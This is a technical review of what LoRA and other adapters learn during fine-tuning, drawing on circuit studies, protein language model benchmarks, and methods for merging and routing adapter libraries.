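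In this experiment, the wrapper only imitated a new skill, since it failed on text without the shortcut. With a higher learning rate and no shortcut in the training data, however, fine-tuning did change which letters the model attended to. The main finding also held for small models that write children's stories. After fine-tuning had discouraged plot twists, these models relearned them faster than a model that had never seen any.

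LoRA freezes the pretrained weights, so they retain the model's original abilities. Whether the adapted model still uses those abilities to do the new task is an open question.

### New circuits in harder tasks

These early results may reflect the choice of tasks, since the pretrained model already had a useful skill. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies arithmetic tasks at which pretrained models did badly. LoRA raised the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B from 18.3% to 80.5% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 15.7% to 92.7% on continuing number sequences. The researchers scored the importance of every connection between parts of the network and kept the top 5% as the circuit. During training, its connections changed two to three times as much as the parts they joined, and the lowest layers changed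 least. Full fine-tuning gave a similar pattern.

They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits. The changes they found mattered for the task. Accuracy on addition and subtraction was 82.7% when they gave a higher LoRA rank to the five layers whose connections had changed most, and 77.5% when they gave it to five random layers.

However, a "new" connection here is an existing one that has become important enough to enter the top 5%, since a Transformer's later layers always have access to the output of its earlier layers. This change could mean that the model learned a method of calculation, or that it began to send numbers to parts that could already process them. The method also found circuits that reproduced over 70% of the pretrained models' behaviour, even though most of the models' answers were wrong. Finding a circuit for a task in a pretrained model therefore doesn't prove that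 the model can do the task.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) falls between these positions. It compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama models on anchoring, in which a number in the prompt influences the model's estimate. Many of the most important connections are the same in both versions, but their order of importance differs.

### When ablation misleads

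Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads that became part of a model's circuit only after reasoning training. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B added many such heads to the circuit, mostly in the middle and higher layers, and most of them stayed. In a small Llama model they appeared in the lower and middle layers, so the location depends on the base model. GRPO added only a few, which appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO mostly makes better use of existing knowledge.

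These heads all existed before training, so "new" again means newly important. The researchers also traced each model's circuit on answers typical of that model, so some of the heads may reflect a change in writing style.

Ablation gave contradictory results. Switching off the new heads lowered a 1.5B reasoning model's AIME24 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, but raised the 7B version's score from 40.0% to 53.3%. That gain is four of the test's 30 problems and could be partly chance, but it hardly suggests that the heads were necessary. Switching off heads that the 1.5B model used for trivia questions lowered its score on every reasoning test to zero, probably because this broke something the model needs for all text rather than a store of mathematical knowledge.

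Other parts of a network can also compensate for a missing one. Park and colleagues found that models with optional explicit reasoning used a broader set of heads when the user turned it off. If ablating part of an adapter has little effect, that part may still contain the knowledge, because the model may have another way to reach the same answer. A large effect is just as ambiguous, because the part may have held the knowledge or only passed it on.

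## Evidence from protein models

Protein research offers a more direct comparison than switching off parts of an adapter. Biologists often train a small predictor on the output of a frozen protein language model, then repeat the training with an adapter added to the model. The difference between the two scores shows how much the adapter adds to what the predictor could already read from the frozen model's output.

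### What a protein language model learns

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and biologists write it as a string of letters. Most of the models in these studies were trained to predict hidden letters in millions of natural sequences. This requires some knowledge of biology, because evolution removes most sequences that don't work. For example, when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other. A model that uses such patterns learns something about the protein's shape without being given it. *Advancing bioinformatics with language models*, a 2026 review, lists structure prediction, function annotation and mutation-effect prediction among the uses of these models.

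Pretraining on sequences alone includes no laboratory measurements, such as melting temperatures or the brightness of fluorescent proteins. The pretraining data may include a test protein's sequence, but not its measured value. This avoids a problem with the mathematics results, where Qwen's pretraining data may have included the test problems.

### Frozen features, LoRA and full fine-tuning

A protein model computes a list of numbers for each amino acid, called its features or embedding. In ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta, the version with 650 million weights produces 1,280 numbers per amino acid. The way to use these features that takes the least compute is to freeze the network and train a small predictor on the last layer's features, often averaged over the whole protein. A second way is to add a LoRA module and train it together with the predictor. A third is full fine-tuning,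 which trains all the network's weights along with the predictor.

Schmirler, Heinzinger and Rost (2024), in *Fine-tuning protein language models boosts predictions across diverse tasks*, suggest several reasons why fine-tuning may do better than using frozen features. Training may move information from the middle layers to the last layer, where the predictor can use it. It may also find a better way to combine the sequence positions than a plain average. Or the network may learn something from the task's data that it did not learn in pretraining. Only this last gain would come from new knowledge, so the performance gap between frozen features and LoRA can overstate how much the adapter learned.

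A small gap is easier to interpret. If the predictor does as well without the adapter, the frozen features already contained what the task needed, and the predictor only had to learn to use them.

### LoRA gains on 11 datasets

In *SEQPROFT*, Zhang and Liu (2024) measured this gap on 11 datasets with three sizes of ESM-2. LoRA improved 32 of the 33 results. The exception was solubility with the 150-million-weight model, where the score fell from 0.505 to 0.493. The table shows eight of the datasets for the smallest and largest models. The first three rows give percentages of correct answers, and the others give scores with a maximum of 1. For melting temperature, GFP and GB1, the score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the proteins in exactly the measured order and about 0 if it guesses.

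| Task | 35M, frozen | 35M, LoRA | 650M, frozen | 650M, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure | 74.5 | 75.2 | 81.8 | 82.5 |
| Location in the cell | 75.0 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 83.0 |
| Fold type | 57.7 | 61.9 | 64.6 | 68.2 |
| Enzyme class | 0.732 | 0.798 | 0.848 | 0.887 |
| Melting temperature | 0.671 | 0.682 | 0.690 | 0.708 |
| Solubility | 0.488 | 0.508 | 0.523 | 0.546 |
| Brightness of GFP mutants | 0.621 | 0.684 | 0.633 | 0.684 |
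| Fitness of GB1 mutants | 0.811 | 0.942 | 0.888 | 0.958 |

Whether a larger backbone or an adapter helps more depends on the task. For secondary structure (whether each amino acid belongs to a helix, a strand or neither), the larger backbone added 7.3 points and LoRA only 0.7. For mutants of GFP, a fluorescent protein, the larger backbone added 0.012 and LoRA added 0.063 to the smaller model's score. With LoRA, both models reached the same score.

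Zhang and Liu used only one random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. But their frozen models had an unusually capable predictor, with its own attention layer and a learned weighting of positions, so the remaining gaps are less likely to come from crudely averaging over positions.

The rank of the LoRA module hardly affected the scores. On the smallest model, ranks 1 and 32 scored 0.944 and 0.942 on GB1, and 0.779 and 0.798 on enzyme class. The datasets are small enough that even the rank-1 module had room to learn the task from scratch, so this result doesn't suggest that the adapter only elicits what the pretrained model already has, as it might in language models. The smallest model has 12 layers, each with four 480-by-480 attention matrices, so a rank-1 module on them has about 46,000 weights. At 2 bits per weight, it could store about 92,000 bits, or 13 bits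 for each of the 6,988 measurements in the GB1 training set.

### Tasks where frozen features are enough

Schmirler and colleagues also found little gain on secondary structure. They compared eight models on eight tasks, using rank-4 LoRA for the larger models and full fine-tuning for some of the smaller ones. Adaptation improved the score in 59 of the 64 combinations, but in their detailed comparison on secondary structure, LoRA added at most 1.2 percentage points. They suggest that pretraining may already have captured secondary structure, or that the predictions may be close to the best achievable.

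The results from *SEQPROFT* make the second reason unlikely for small models. With LoRA, the 35-million-weight model reached 75.2%, while the largest frozen model reached 81.8%, so there was still room to improve. Training an adapter on 10,792 labelled proteins did not make up for the smaller backbone. The small model may have lacked knowledge or been too small to carry out the necessary computation.

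An adapter can even make predictions worse. In *Democratizing protein language models with parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, Sledzieski, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2024) trained either LoRA modules or all the weights in the last few layers of ESM-2 for two tasks. The first was to predict whether two proteins interact, and the second was to predict the symmetry of the complex that a protein forms with copies of itself. The score summarises how well a model finds true cases while avoiding false alarms. Guessing scores about 0.5 on the first task and 0.055 on the second.

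| Task | Frozen features | LoRA | Fine-tuning of last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein interactions | 0.684 | 0.600 | 0.623 |
| Symmetry of complexes | 0.238 | 0.400 | 0.489 |

On the interaction task, the predictor on frozen features did best, with 88,769 trained weights. Its advantage is less certain because the three methods scored between 0.620 and 0.632 on the validation data, which Sledzieski and colleagues used to choose settings. In a separate comparison of ranks, a LoRA model with the same number of trained weights as the one in the table scored 0.633. But no LoRA module, at ranks from 1 to 64, matched the frozen-feature predictor's 0.684 on the test data, so the adapter evidently added nothing useful.

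On symmetry, LoRA closed about two thirds of the gap between frozen features and fine-tuning, with 0.66 million trained weights instead of 158 million. The gain came mainly from rare kinds of symmetry. For several common kinds, frozen features did about as well as LoRA. The frozen features may contain little about the rare kinds, or they may contain the information but a simple predictor can't learn to recognise those kinds from a few examples. Training a larger predictor on frozen features from every layer would help distinguish between these explanations.

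### Measured effects of mutations

Adaptation helps most when the task is to predict how mutations change one particular protein. Schmirler and colleagues tested models on three such datasets, for GFP, GB1 (part of a protein that binds antibodies) and AAV (a shell protein of a virus used in gene therapy). All the models improved substantially, and small ones did about as well as large ones. The team concludes that performance on these tasks depended less on pretraining than on the network's architecture. Results from small ESM-2 models trained from random weights supported their view that a network can learn such tasks directly from the measurements.

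One reason for the large gains is that averaging features over all positions dilutes the effect of a mutation. If one amino acid out of 265 changes, its own features make up only 1/265 of the average. An adapter can learn to make the important positions stand out. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Liu's predictor learned its own weighting of positions, and LoRA still raised the smallest model's GB1 score from 0.811 to 0.942.

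*PLMFit* (Bikias, Stamkopoulos and Reddy, 2025) compared frozen features, LoRA and bottleneck adapters with a baseline that uses no pretrained model. The baseline was a small predictor trained on one-hot encodings, which record which of the 20 amino acids is at each position in a protein. The comparison covered more than 3,150 experiments and pretrained models with up to 15 billion weights.

When the training data contained many mutants similar to those in the test set, pretraining made little difference. On a random split of the AAV data, with 66,066 training examples, the median result from frozen features was 3.2% below the one-hot predictor and the median from fine-tuning was 4.0% above it. On GB1, the figures were 5.6% below and 2.9% above. The one-hot predictor, which has no information about other proteins, had learned nearly everything from the measurements. An adapter that does equally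 well on this task has probably also learned it from the measurements, and removing the adapter would remove most of the model's ability to do the task.

The result was different when the predictors were trained on only 1,170 AAV variants with single mutations and tested on variants with several. The one-hot predictor scored 0.565. Frozen features from two of the three model families, ProteinBERT and ProGen2, averaged 0.44, but fine-tuning with adapters raised the average to 0.75. The best result was 0.83, from LoRA on a ProGen2 model with 6.4 billion weights.

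Neither the measurements nor the frozen features were enough here, at least with these predictors. Most likely, the adapter learned from the measurements which changes matter in this protein, while the backbone supplied general knowledge about how amino acids affect one another. If so, the competence depends on both. But Bikias and colleagues did not train the same adapters on backbones with random weights, so part of the gain could come from the architecture.

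A very small training set may not be enough to train an adapter. With only 29 GB1 variants for training, the best configuration used frozen features and scored 0.457.

### Random backbones and better pretraining

In *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, Li, Amini and colleagues (2024) studied how much frozen features depend on pretraining. They compared pretrained models with models that had random weights and with models whose pretrained weights had been shuffled, which keeps the weights' typical sizes but destroys what they encode. In 370 experiments, they trained simple linear predictors on features from ESM models and from CARP, a family of protein models with a different architecture. They did not test LoRA.

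The table shows results for ESM-1b, an earlier model with 650 million weights. The first two rows show accuracy, and the others show rank correlations. The training data are single and double mutants in the first AAV row and only single mutants in the second.

| Task | One-hot | Random weights | Shuffled weights | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
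| Location in the cell | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Melting temperature | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| GB1, random split | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| AAV, one or two mutations | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| AAV, one mutation | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| GB1, one or two mutations | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Pretraining supplied nearly all of the useful information for secondary structure, but none that a linear predictor could use for GB1 with few training examples. On AAV with single mutants, ESM-1b did slightly better than its random version, but Li and colleagues found no significant advantage for pretraining across the models tested.

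They then tested whether better pretraining leads to better predictions. Accuracy on secondary structure rose with larger models, deeper layers and longer pretraining, but accuracy on the other tasks did not rise consistently, even where pretrained features were clearly better than random ones. Most of the gain on these other tasks came from the first three to five layers of models with more than 30 layers, so the tasks seem to rely on simple features that a model learns early. Bikias and colleagues similarly found that the first quarter of the layers was enough to predict mutations on the easier splits.

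Li and colleagues counted a task as improving with better pretraining only if the correlation between pretraining quality and task score was above 0.9, a strict cutoff that they acknowledge is arbitrary. The correlation for location in the cell was 0.83, which suggests some benefit from better pretraining. Their result on melting temperature also conflicts with that of Bikias and colleagues, who found that deeper layers did help. The two groups used different models, and Bikias and colleagues adapted theirs as well as reading out frozen features.

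Predictors trained on frozen features usually scored lower than fully fine-tuned models of the same architecture. On melting temperature, for example, ESM-1b scored 0.58 with frozen features and 0.67 after full fine-tuning. Pretraining accounts for most of this ability, since the random network scored only 0.32, but fine-tuning adds something that a linear predictor can't extract from the last layer.

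The random split of GB1 allows a rough comparison across studies, because Li and colleagues trained and tested on the same numbers of proteins as Zhang and Liu. The one-hot encoding and the random network both scored 0.79, the frozen features of ESM-1b scored 0.88, and those of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 scored 0.888. Adding LoRA to ESM-2 raised the score to 0.958. These results don't include LoRA on a random backbone. A score of about 0.95 there would show that this task doesn't require the backbone's pretrained knowledge, while a much lower score would show that the adapter builds on it.

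Comparisons with a weak baseline can exaggerate the value of pretraining. On the AAV split with single mutations, one-hot encoding scored 0.19 with Li and colleagues' linear predictor and 0.565 with Bikias and colleagues' more carefully tuned one. Both tests used 1,170 labelled variants and 81,413 test variants. Frozen features scoring 0.44 would beat the first baseline but not the second.

### Text models that learn about proteins

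In all these experiments, the backbone had already learned from millions of proteins. Some researchers instead start with a model trained mainly on ordinary text, which probably included descriptions of proteins but relatively few protein sequences. The adapter and any other weights they train then have to supply most of the knowledge about sequences.

In *ProLLaMA*, Lv, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA2-7B on proteins in two stages. They first trained it to continue protein sequences, using 90% of a collection of 52.8 million and keeping the rest for testing. They then trained it on instructions based on 6.35 million proteins and 11,268 superfamilies, which are groups of related proteins. Each protein appeared in two tasks: naming its superfamily, and writing a protein that belongs to a given superfamily. This produced 12.7 million examples, and they used 90% of them for training.

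The finished model named the exact superfamily for 62% of 10,000 test proteins. It also wrote new sequences, for which a structure-prediction program gave an average confidence of 66.5 out of 100. That is close to the 68.3 for natural proteins and above the 61.1 for ProGen2, a model trained on proteins from the start. Such scores suggest that a sequence would fold into a plausible shape, but only a laboratory test could confirm it.

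ProLLaMA's adapter is large. Lv and colleagues report 328 million trained weights in the first stage and 160 million in the second. The first figure assumes that they removed words irrelevant to proteins from the model's vocabulary, which shrinks its input and output layers. But according to the appendix, the reported results come from models with the full vocabulary. For these models, the first stage trained 582 million weights, with about 320 million in rank-128 LoRA modules and 262 million in the input and output layers.

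The number of trained weights is 90% of the number in the 650-million-weight ESM-2 model, which is enough for a protein language model in its own right. But they could not have memorised most of the training sequences. Even if the proteins averaged only 100 amino acids, the sequences would contain about 20 billion bits at 4.3 bits per amino acid, while the trained weights could store about 1.2 billion at 2 bits per weight. To predict new sequences well, they had to learn general patterns.

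The text backbone's contribution is less clear. It supplied the English needed to follow instructions, and its attention layers may already have been good at tracking patterns in long sequences. Lv and colleagues say that general language models have no inherent knowledge of protein patterns, but they did not report how LLaMA2 performed before the protein training or how the same training worked from random weights. Mol-Instructions, a text model for chemistry and biology that was not trained on a large collection of proteins, offers a partial comparison. Its sequences got an average confidence of only 37.1, so the protein data apparently mattered a great deal.

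Recovering the original LLaMA2 from ProLLaMA would require removing the LoRA modules and restoring the original input and output layers, which training also changed.

### An adapter that behaves like a lookup table

Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko (2026), in *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation*, gave a text model a harder task and much less data. They trained Mistral's 3-billion-weight Ministral model to read an amino acid sequence and write which organism the protein comes from and what it does. The training data came from about 73,000 proteins described by expert curators. The rank-64 LoRA module had 135 million weights, 3.39% of the total, and the other weights stayed frozen.

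A GPT model graded the answers for 1,444 test proteins from 0 to 10. It rated 12.7% of the descriptions equivalent to the curators' text and gave 56.6% a score of 0 or 1. The tested model usually either reproduced the right description almost exactly or wrote a fluent description of a different protein. It named the right organism for 40.4% of the proteins, and only half the time when its description was perfect.

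Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko compare this behaviour to retrieval. The same protein often has nearly the same description in different species, so a model that has stored the human version can give the right function for the pig version and still name the wrong animal. The adapter was large enough to work this way, since it could hold about 270 million bits. The curators' descriptions in the test set had a median length of 220 characters, and 73,000 descriptions of that length would take up about 130 million bits as plain text.

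Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko acknowledge that the random split between training and test data did not keep related proteins apart. Some of the best answers may therefore be for proteins closely related to those in the training data. A stricter split would show how much the adapter had learned about protein sequences in general.

The answers also cited scientific papers, as the curators' descriptions do, but 96.9% of the answers with citations included at least one paper that the curators had not cited. A paper's catalogue number can't be inferred from an amino acid sequence, so the adapter could learn the format of a citation from the training data but could supply the right number only by memorising it. The study has no results for the model before training, so it is hard to separate the adapter's knowledge of proteins from the backbone's knowledge of scientific writing. The model clearly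 failed on most test proteins, which suggests that the backbone could do little without a matching pattern in the adapter.

### Protein families that are rare in pretraining

A protein model's pretraining data may include little from some protein families. *Fine-tuning protein language models unlocks the potential of underrepresented viral proteomes* (2025) reports that parameter-efficient fine-tuning on viral proteins helped models separate families and other related groups more clearly, even when the sequences had little in common. The adapted models also produced more accurate alignments, which match corresponding positions in related proteins.

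The improvement in grouping is weak evidence that the models learned new biology, because one of the best training methods directly rewards a model for placing related proteins close together. Training could achieve this by rearranging features the model already had. Better alignments are more informative, since they depend on individual positions. To show that rare families require more teaching, researchers could give the same training to common families and compare the gains. They could also use, as a control, a model whose developers deliberately left one family out of pretraining.

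### Sharing adapters on SaprotHub

Biologists share trained adapters through SaprotHub, an online collection built around a single backbone, SaProt. According to Zhang and Liu, SaProt learns from encoded three-dimensional structures as well as sequences. A laboratory can train an adapter on its own measurements and publish it for other laboratories to attach to their copies of SaProt.

How much knowledge one laboratory gives another by sharing an adapter depends on the task. If the adapter predicts secondary structure, the second laboratory could get most of the same benefit by training a small predictor on the backbone's frozen features. But an adapter trained on the mutations of one protein would pass on much of what the first laboratory learned from its experiments, which the backbone could not supply.

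## Combining adapters and building LoRA libraries

A laboratory that downloads an adapter from SaprotHub gets what one other laboratory learned. Developers also want to combine adapters trained by different people, so that a model can do tasks no single adapter covers. When this works, the adapters may hold complementary knowledge, or they may only elicit a skill the backbone already had. Controls such as random adapters, invented facts and adapters trained on the wrong document help distinguish these explanations.

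### Stacking and learned mixing

MAD-X, which Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues introduced in 2020, stacks two bottleneck adapters in each layer of a multilingual model. A language adapter learns from ordinary text in one language. A task adapter sits on top of it and learns from labelled examples, such as English sentences with the names of people and places marked. If h is the layer's internal representation, L the language adapter and T the task adapter, the output is

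T(L(h))

To do the same task in Swahili, the user keeps the task adapter and replaces the English language adapter with a Swahili one. This requires no labelled Swahili examples, but success doesn't show what the language adapter holds. The adapter may mostly elicit what the backbone already learned if the pretraining data included plenty of Swahili, but it has to supply much of the vocabulary and grammar if the data included none.

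AdapterFusion (2021) runs several task adapters side by side and learns how to mix their outputs for a new task. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, describe the mixer as an attention step that compares the backbone's representation h with each adapter's output z:

output = s₁Vz₁ + s₂Vz₂ + … + sₙVzₙ, with sᵢ proportional to e^((Qh)·(Kzᵢ))

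The mixer's matrices Q, K and V are trained on the new task's data. In a layer that represents each token with 768 numbers, they have about 1.8 million weights, 18 times as many as a bottleneck adapter that compresses to 64 numbers. Some of the gain on a new task may therefore come from what the mixer learned rather than from the adapters.

LoraHub (2024) learns much less, only a single coefficient w for each LoRA module. It picks the modules at random from a collection and searches for coefficients that work well on a few examples of the new task. *GRAFT* (2026), a paper on reusing LoRA modules across backbones, also describes LoRA-Flow, a more flexible method whose coefficients vary by layer and by generated token.

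### Merging adapters into one

Merging combines several LoRA modules into one set of weights. Leaving out the constant α/r, the simplest merge of n modules is a weighted sum of their products:

W + c₁B₁A₁ + c₂B₂A₂ + … + cₙBₙAₙ

Simple averaging sets every c to 1/n. Adapter files store A and B instead of their product, so it is tempting to average the A matrices and the B matrices separately. For two adapters, this gives

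½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼B₁A₁ + ¼B₂A₂ + ¼B₁A₂ + ¼B₂A₁

Averaging the products gives

½B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂

Suppose adapter 1 covers tax law, adapter 2 covers chemistry, and a tax question x activates only the tax adapter, so A₂x is zero. Averaging the products gives ½B₁A₁x, which is half the intended correction. Averaging the matrices separately gives ¼B₁A₁x + ¼B₂A₁x, which reduces the tax correction to a quarter of its strength and adds a chemistry correction that training never linked to this input.

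The damage depends on how similar the adapters are. If both started from the same random A and training hardly changed it, as in the RoBERTa modules that Zhu and colleagues compared, A₁ and A₂ are nearly equal and the two methods give nearly the same result.

With n different adapters, separate averaging reduces each product to 1/n² of its strength. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) made this mistake in *Mostly Reading* when merging adapters for different documents. Merged adapters kept 82% of the individual adapters' score with four documents but only 62% with 32, and they at first attributed the decline to merging itself. Multiplying the summed matrices by 1/√n instead of 1/n leaves each product at 1/n of its strength. This change removed the whole decline, even though it keeps the cross terms.

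Concatenation avoids cross terms by placing the B matrices side by side and stacking the A matrices vertically. Their product is exactly B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, but the combined module has a higher rank. LoRA Soups (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds learned weights to this sum. The *Position* paper by Chen and colleagues acknowledges that LoRA Soups helped models combine separately trained skills on hard mathematics problems, but notes that it needs additional data for the target task. The problems are also mostly GSM8K questions with the size of the numbers changed, so their form was already familiar.

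TIES is designed to merge adapters without their changes cancelling out. It sets the smallest changes in each adapter to zero, chooses the dominant sign for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. If three adapters change a weight by +3, +1 and −2, a plain average gives +0.67, while TIES drops the −2 and gives +2.

The merge method affects how easily an operator can later remove an adapter. Subtracting cᵢBᵢAᵢ removes an adapter exactly from a weighted sum. After TIES or separate averaging, the operator has to repeat the merge without that adapter, because its weights have affected what the other adapters contribute.

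### Routing with Arrow

A merged model uses the same mixture for every input, whereas a router can choose different adapters for different inputs. Ostapenko, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs*, propose a router called Arrow that needs neither training nor access to the adapters' data. It uses the input direction to which an adapter responds most strongly as the adapter's address:

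vᵢ = the vector v of length 1 for which BᵢAᵢv is longest

Singular value decomposition finds this direction. At rank 1 it is simply the single row of A, scaled to length 1. For each token in each layer, Arrow scores adapter i by

|vᵢ · h|

where h is the token's current representation. The absolute value is necessary because v and −v fit the definition equally well. Arrow keeps the k adapters with the highest scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines the adapters with these weights.

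Ostapenko and colleagues trained one rank-4 module for each of 256 tasks, then tested the library on ten other tasks, including common-sense questions, school science and programming. They also built a smaller library by sorting the 256 tasks into ten groups, based on how similar their modules' weights were, and training one module per group. The table gives average accuracy on the ten new tasks without further training.

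| Method | Phi-2 (2.8B) | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone alone | 63.8 | 59.5 |
| Full fine-tuning on all tasks | 65.6 | – |
| One module trained on all tasks | 65.5 | 63.1 |
| 256 modules, averaged | 64.8 | 61.9 |
| 256 modules, Arrow | 66.6 | 64.4 |
| Ten modules, averaged | 67.1 | 64.6 |
| Ten modules, Arrow | 67.4 | 63.9 |

Arrow clearly beat averaging for the large library, and on the original 256 tasks it came close to always choosing the right module. But averaging may be a weak baseline. The paper's formula for combining modules averages the A and B matrices separately, so with 256 equally weighted modules, each module's own product of A and B would be scaled by 1/65,536. The rest of the combined update would come from products of one module's A with another's B.

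Much of the improvement doesn't seem to need specialised knowledge. On Mistral, two sets of school science questions account for 58% of the gain from Arrow and the large library. Accuracy on the easier set rose from 68.9% to 85.7%, but the single module trained on everything reached 84.8% and the average of ten modules reached 86.2%. These differently organised modules probably share a general ability to answer this type of question using knowledge the backbone already had.

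The choice of groups also mattered little. On Phi-2, averaging ten modules trained on random groups of tasks gave 66.4%, compared with 67.1% for groups of similar tasks. A library was more useful as a starting point for further training. A new module trained on a tenth of the usual data for 12 other tasks scored 53.9 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Starting from the ten-module library raised the score to 68.2, or to 67.6 when the library's task groups were random.

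### Public adapters and random ones

Researchers usually test these methods on adapters they trained themselves, on tasks fairly similar to the test tasks. Liu and colleagues instead collected 958 adapters that users had published for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested several ways of combining them on 62 tasks. They allowed 100 examples per task for choosing and weighting the adapters. The same examples are enough to train a new adapter, so they also tried adding one to the mixture. In the table, "tuned merge" is their own method, which learns a separate coefficient for each adapted matrix.

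| Method | Accuracy with public adapters only | Accuracy with the new adapter added |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 30 | 49.6 | 53.6 |
| TIES, 30 adapters | 46.7 | 46.6 |
| Arrow, 30 adapters | 47.1 | 61.3 |
| LoraHub, 30 adapters | 56.3 | 66.3 |
| Tuned merge, 30 adapters | 65.2 | 67.5 |

The backbone scored 46.7% without an adapter and 65.7% with only the new adapter. Combining public adapters could therefore improve greatly on the backbone, but it did no better than training a new adapter on the same 100 examples. When the mixture included the new adapter, the tuned merge scored less than two points above the new adapter alone.

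To test whether this last gain came from knowledge in the public adapters, Liu and colleagues replaced those adapters' weights with random numbers of the same typical size. The mixture of the new adapter and 30 random ones scored 67.2%, almost the same as with real adapters. Random adapters contain no task knowledge, so the gain can't have come from combining knowledge. Liu and colleagues suspect that mixing acts as regularisation, meaning it keeps the model from fitting its few examples too closely, although standard regularisation methods helped less.

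The gain could also come from the trained coefficients. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 matrices that LoRA usually adapts, so merging 30 adapters can involve up to 6,720 coefficients. Donoway and colleagues found that training thousands of parameters at randomly chosen positions can recover most of what full fine-tuning elicits. A tuned merge could work partly in the same way, using the public adapters as directions in which to adjust the backbone. The directions still made some difference, because in merges without the new adapter, public adapters chosen by their performance on the task did better than randomly chosen ones.

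Adapters can transfer something more specific when their tasks are closely related. Liu and colleagues built a second pool from their own adapters for the 62 tasks. Mixtures from this pool scored higher than mixtures of public or random adapters, but leaving out the 20 most useful adapters for a task lowered the score almost to that of random adapters.

### Facts split between two adapters

A stronger test of combination is a question that requires one fact from each of two adapters, such as where a person's spouse lives. Chen and colleagues' marriage and residence adapters, used together, failed on these questions in all models, from 3 to 70 billion weights, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The backbone could not know the answers, because even the versions with real names used shuffled, false relationships. Adding a third adapter trained directly on where people's spouses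 live helped, especially in larger models.

Their theory explains the failure in a one-layer Transformer. Let φ(p) be the pattern of activity that a question p produces inside the MLP. The smallest rank-1 update that changes the answer to p is

ΔW = (new − old) φ(p)ᵀ ÷ ‖φ(p)‖²

where "new" and "old" are vectors that stand for the two answers. For any other question q, the update changes the output by

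(new − old) × [φ(p) · φ(q)] ÷ ‖φ(p)‖²

The fraction equals 1 when q is the same as p, so the answer changes completely. A question about the home of Anna's spouse resembles both "Who is Anna's spouse?" and "Where does Ben live?", so it partly activates both updates, and the output is a mixture of a person and a place. The sum has no step that takes the spouse's name from one adapter and uses it to look up an address in the other, and reweighting the adapters doesn't add one. A network with many layers could in principle do these steps one after the other, so the proof doesn't cover full-sized models, but the experiments suggest that they have the same limitation.

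Chen and colleagues then got the combination to work by giving both adapters extra training on invented people and places, including worked answers that first name the spouse and then say where that person lives. The extra data contained none of the facts in the test. The table shows accuracy with Arrow routing on questions about real names.

| Extra training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
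| None | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Single facts and two-step questions with short answers | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Single facts and worked answers | 85.3 | 94.1 |
| The same, in the marriage adapter only | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| The same, in the residence adapter only | 35.3 | 27.5 |
| Worked answers only | 61.8 | 65.7 |
| Single facts and worked answers for other pairs of relations | 82.4 | 92.2 |

The two adapters must have held the facts already, because the extra data could not supply them, but the model lacked a way to use them together. A worked answer splits the question into two easier ones. Once the model has written "Anna's spouse is Ben", it only has to continue with where Ben lives, which is close to what the residence adapter learned. The theory would predict this, since each step now produces a pattern that one of the updates responds to.

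The method worked much less well in reverse, with extra training on real names and testing on invented ones. Apparently, the adapters work together reliably only if the backbone has been trained on the names.

In mathematics, combining adapters sometimes suppressed a skill the underlying model already had. Chen and colleagues trained adapters on two easier versions of a set of word problems and tested them on a harder version. Averaging the adapters raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 5% to 10%, but lowered that of the specialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct from 68% to 34%. The specialised model normally solves problems with the help of Python code, while the adapters had learned solutions in plain English, which probably kept the model from using its better method.

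The later journal version, *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* (Chen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), adds tests on writing code across languages and on history and geography. It concludes that reuse can succeed when the adapters' training sets share a solution template, such as a pattern of reasoning or reusable code, and that reuse relies more on matching patterns than on logically combining knowledge. This is a fair account of how the adapters work together, but the answers to the two-step questions still depended on facts that only the adapters held.

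### Many small adapters or one large one

Splitting facts among many adapters can increase how much a model recalls, if a router selects the right adapter. Back and colleagues tested this with a telephone list of 64,000 tokens, comparing one large adapter with several small ones that had the same total number of weights and each stored a different part of the list. The large adapter could not recall the whole list reliably, and neither could the model when the list was in its prompt. The small adapters kept high accuracy when a perfect router chose which one to activate.

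A perfect router supplies some of the knowledge itself, since it must encode which adapter holds each name. With 16 adapters, this would take 4 bits per name, compared with about 33 bits for a ten-digit number, so most of the information would still be in the adapters. The small adapters may also have had an advantage in training. If each had its own full training run, it would have been trained on each of its numbers more often than the large adapter was.

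Routing is harder when the right adapter isn't given. For PaperQA, the set of questions about recent machine learning papers, Back and colleagues trained one adapter per paper and chose among them by the text similarity between the question and each paper. This method lost much of the advantage of perfect routing and could do worse than a single adapter trained on all the papers. Arrow and two similar routers did not consistently close the gap with perfect routing. Arrow chooses adapters by the inputs they respond to most strongly, which may be a poor guide to which of several similar papers contains an answer.

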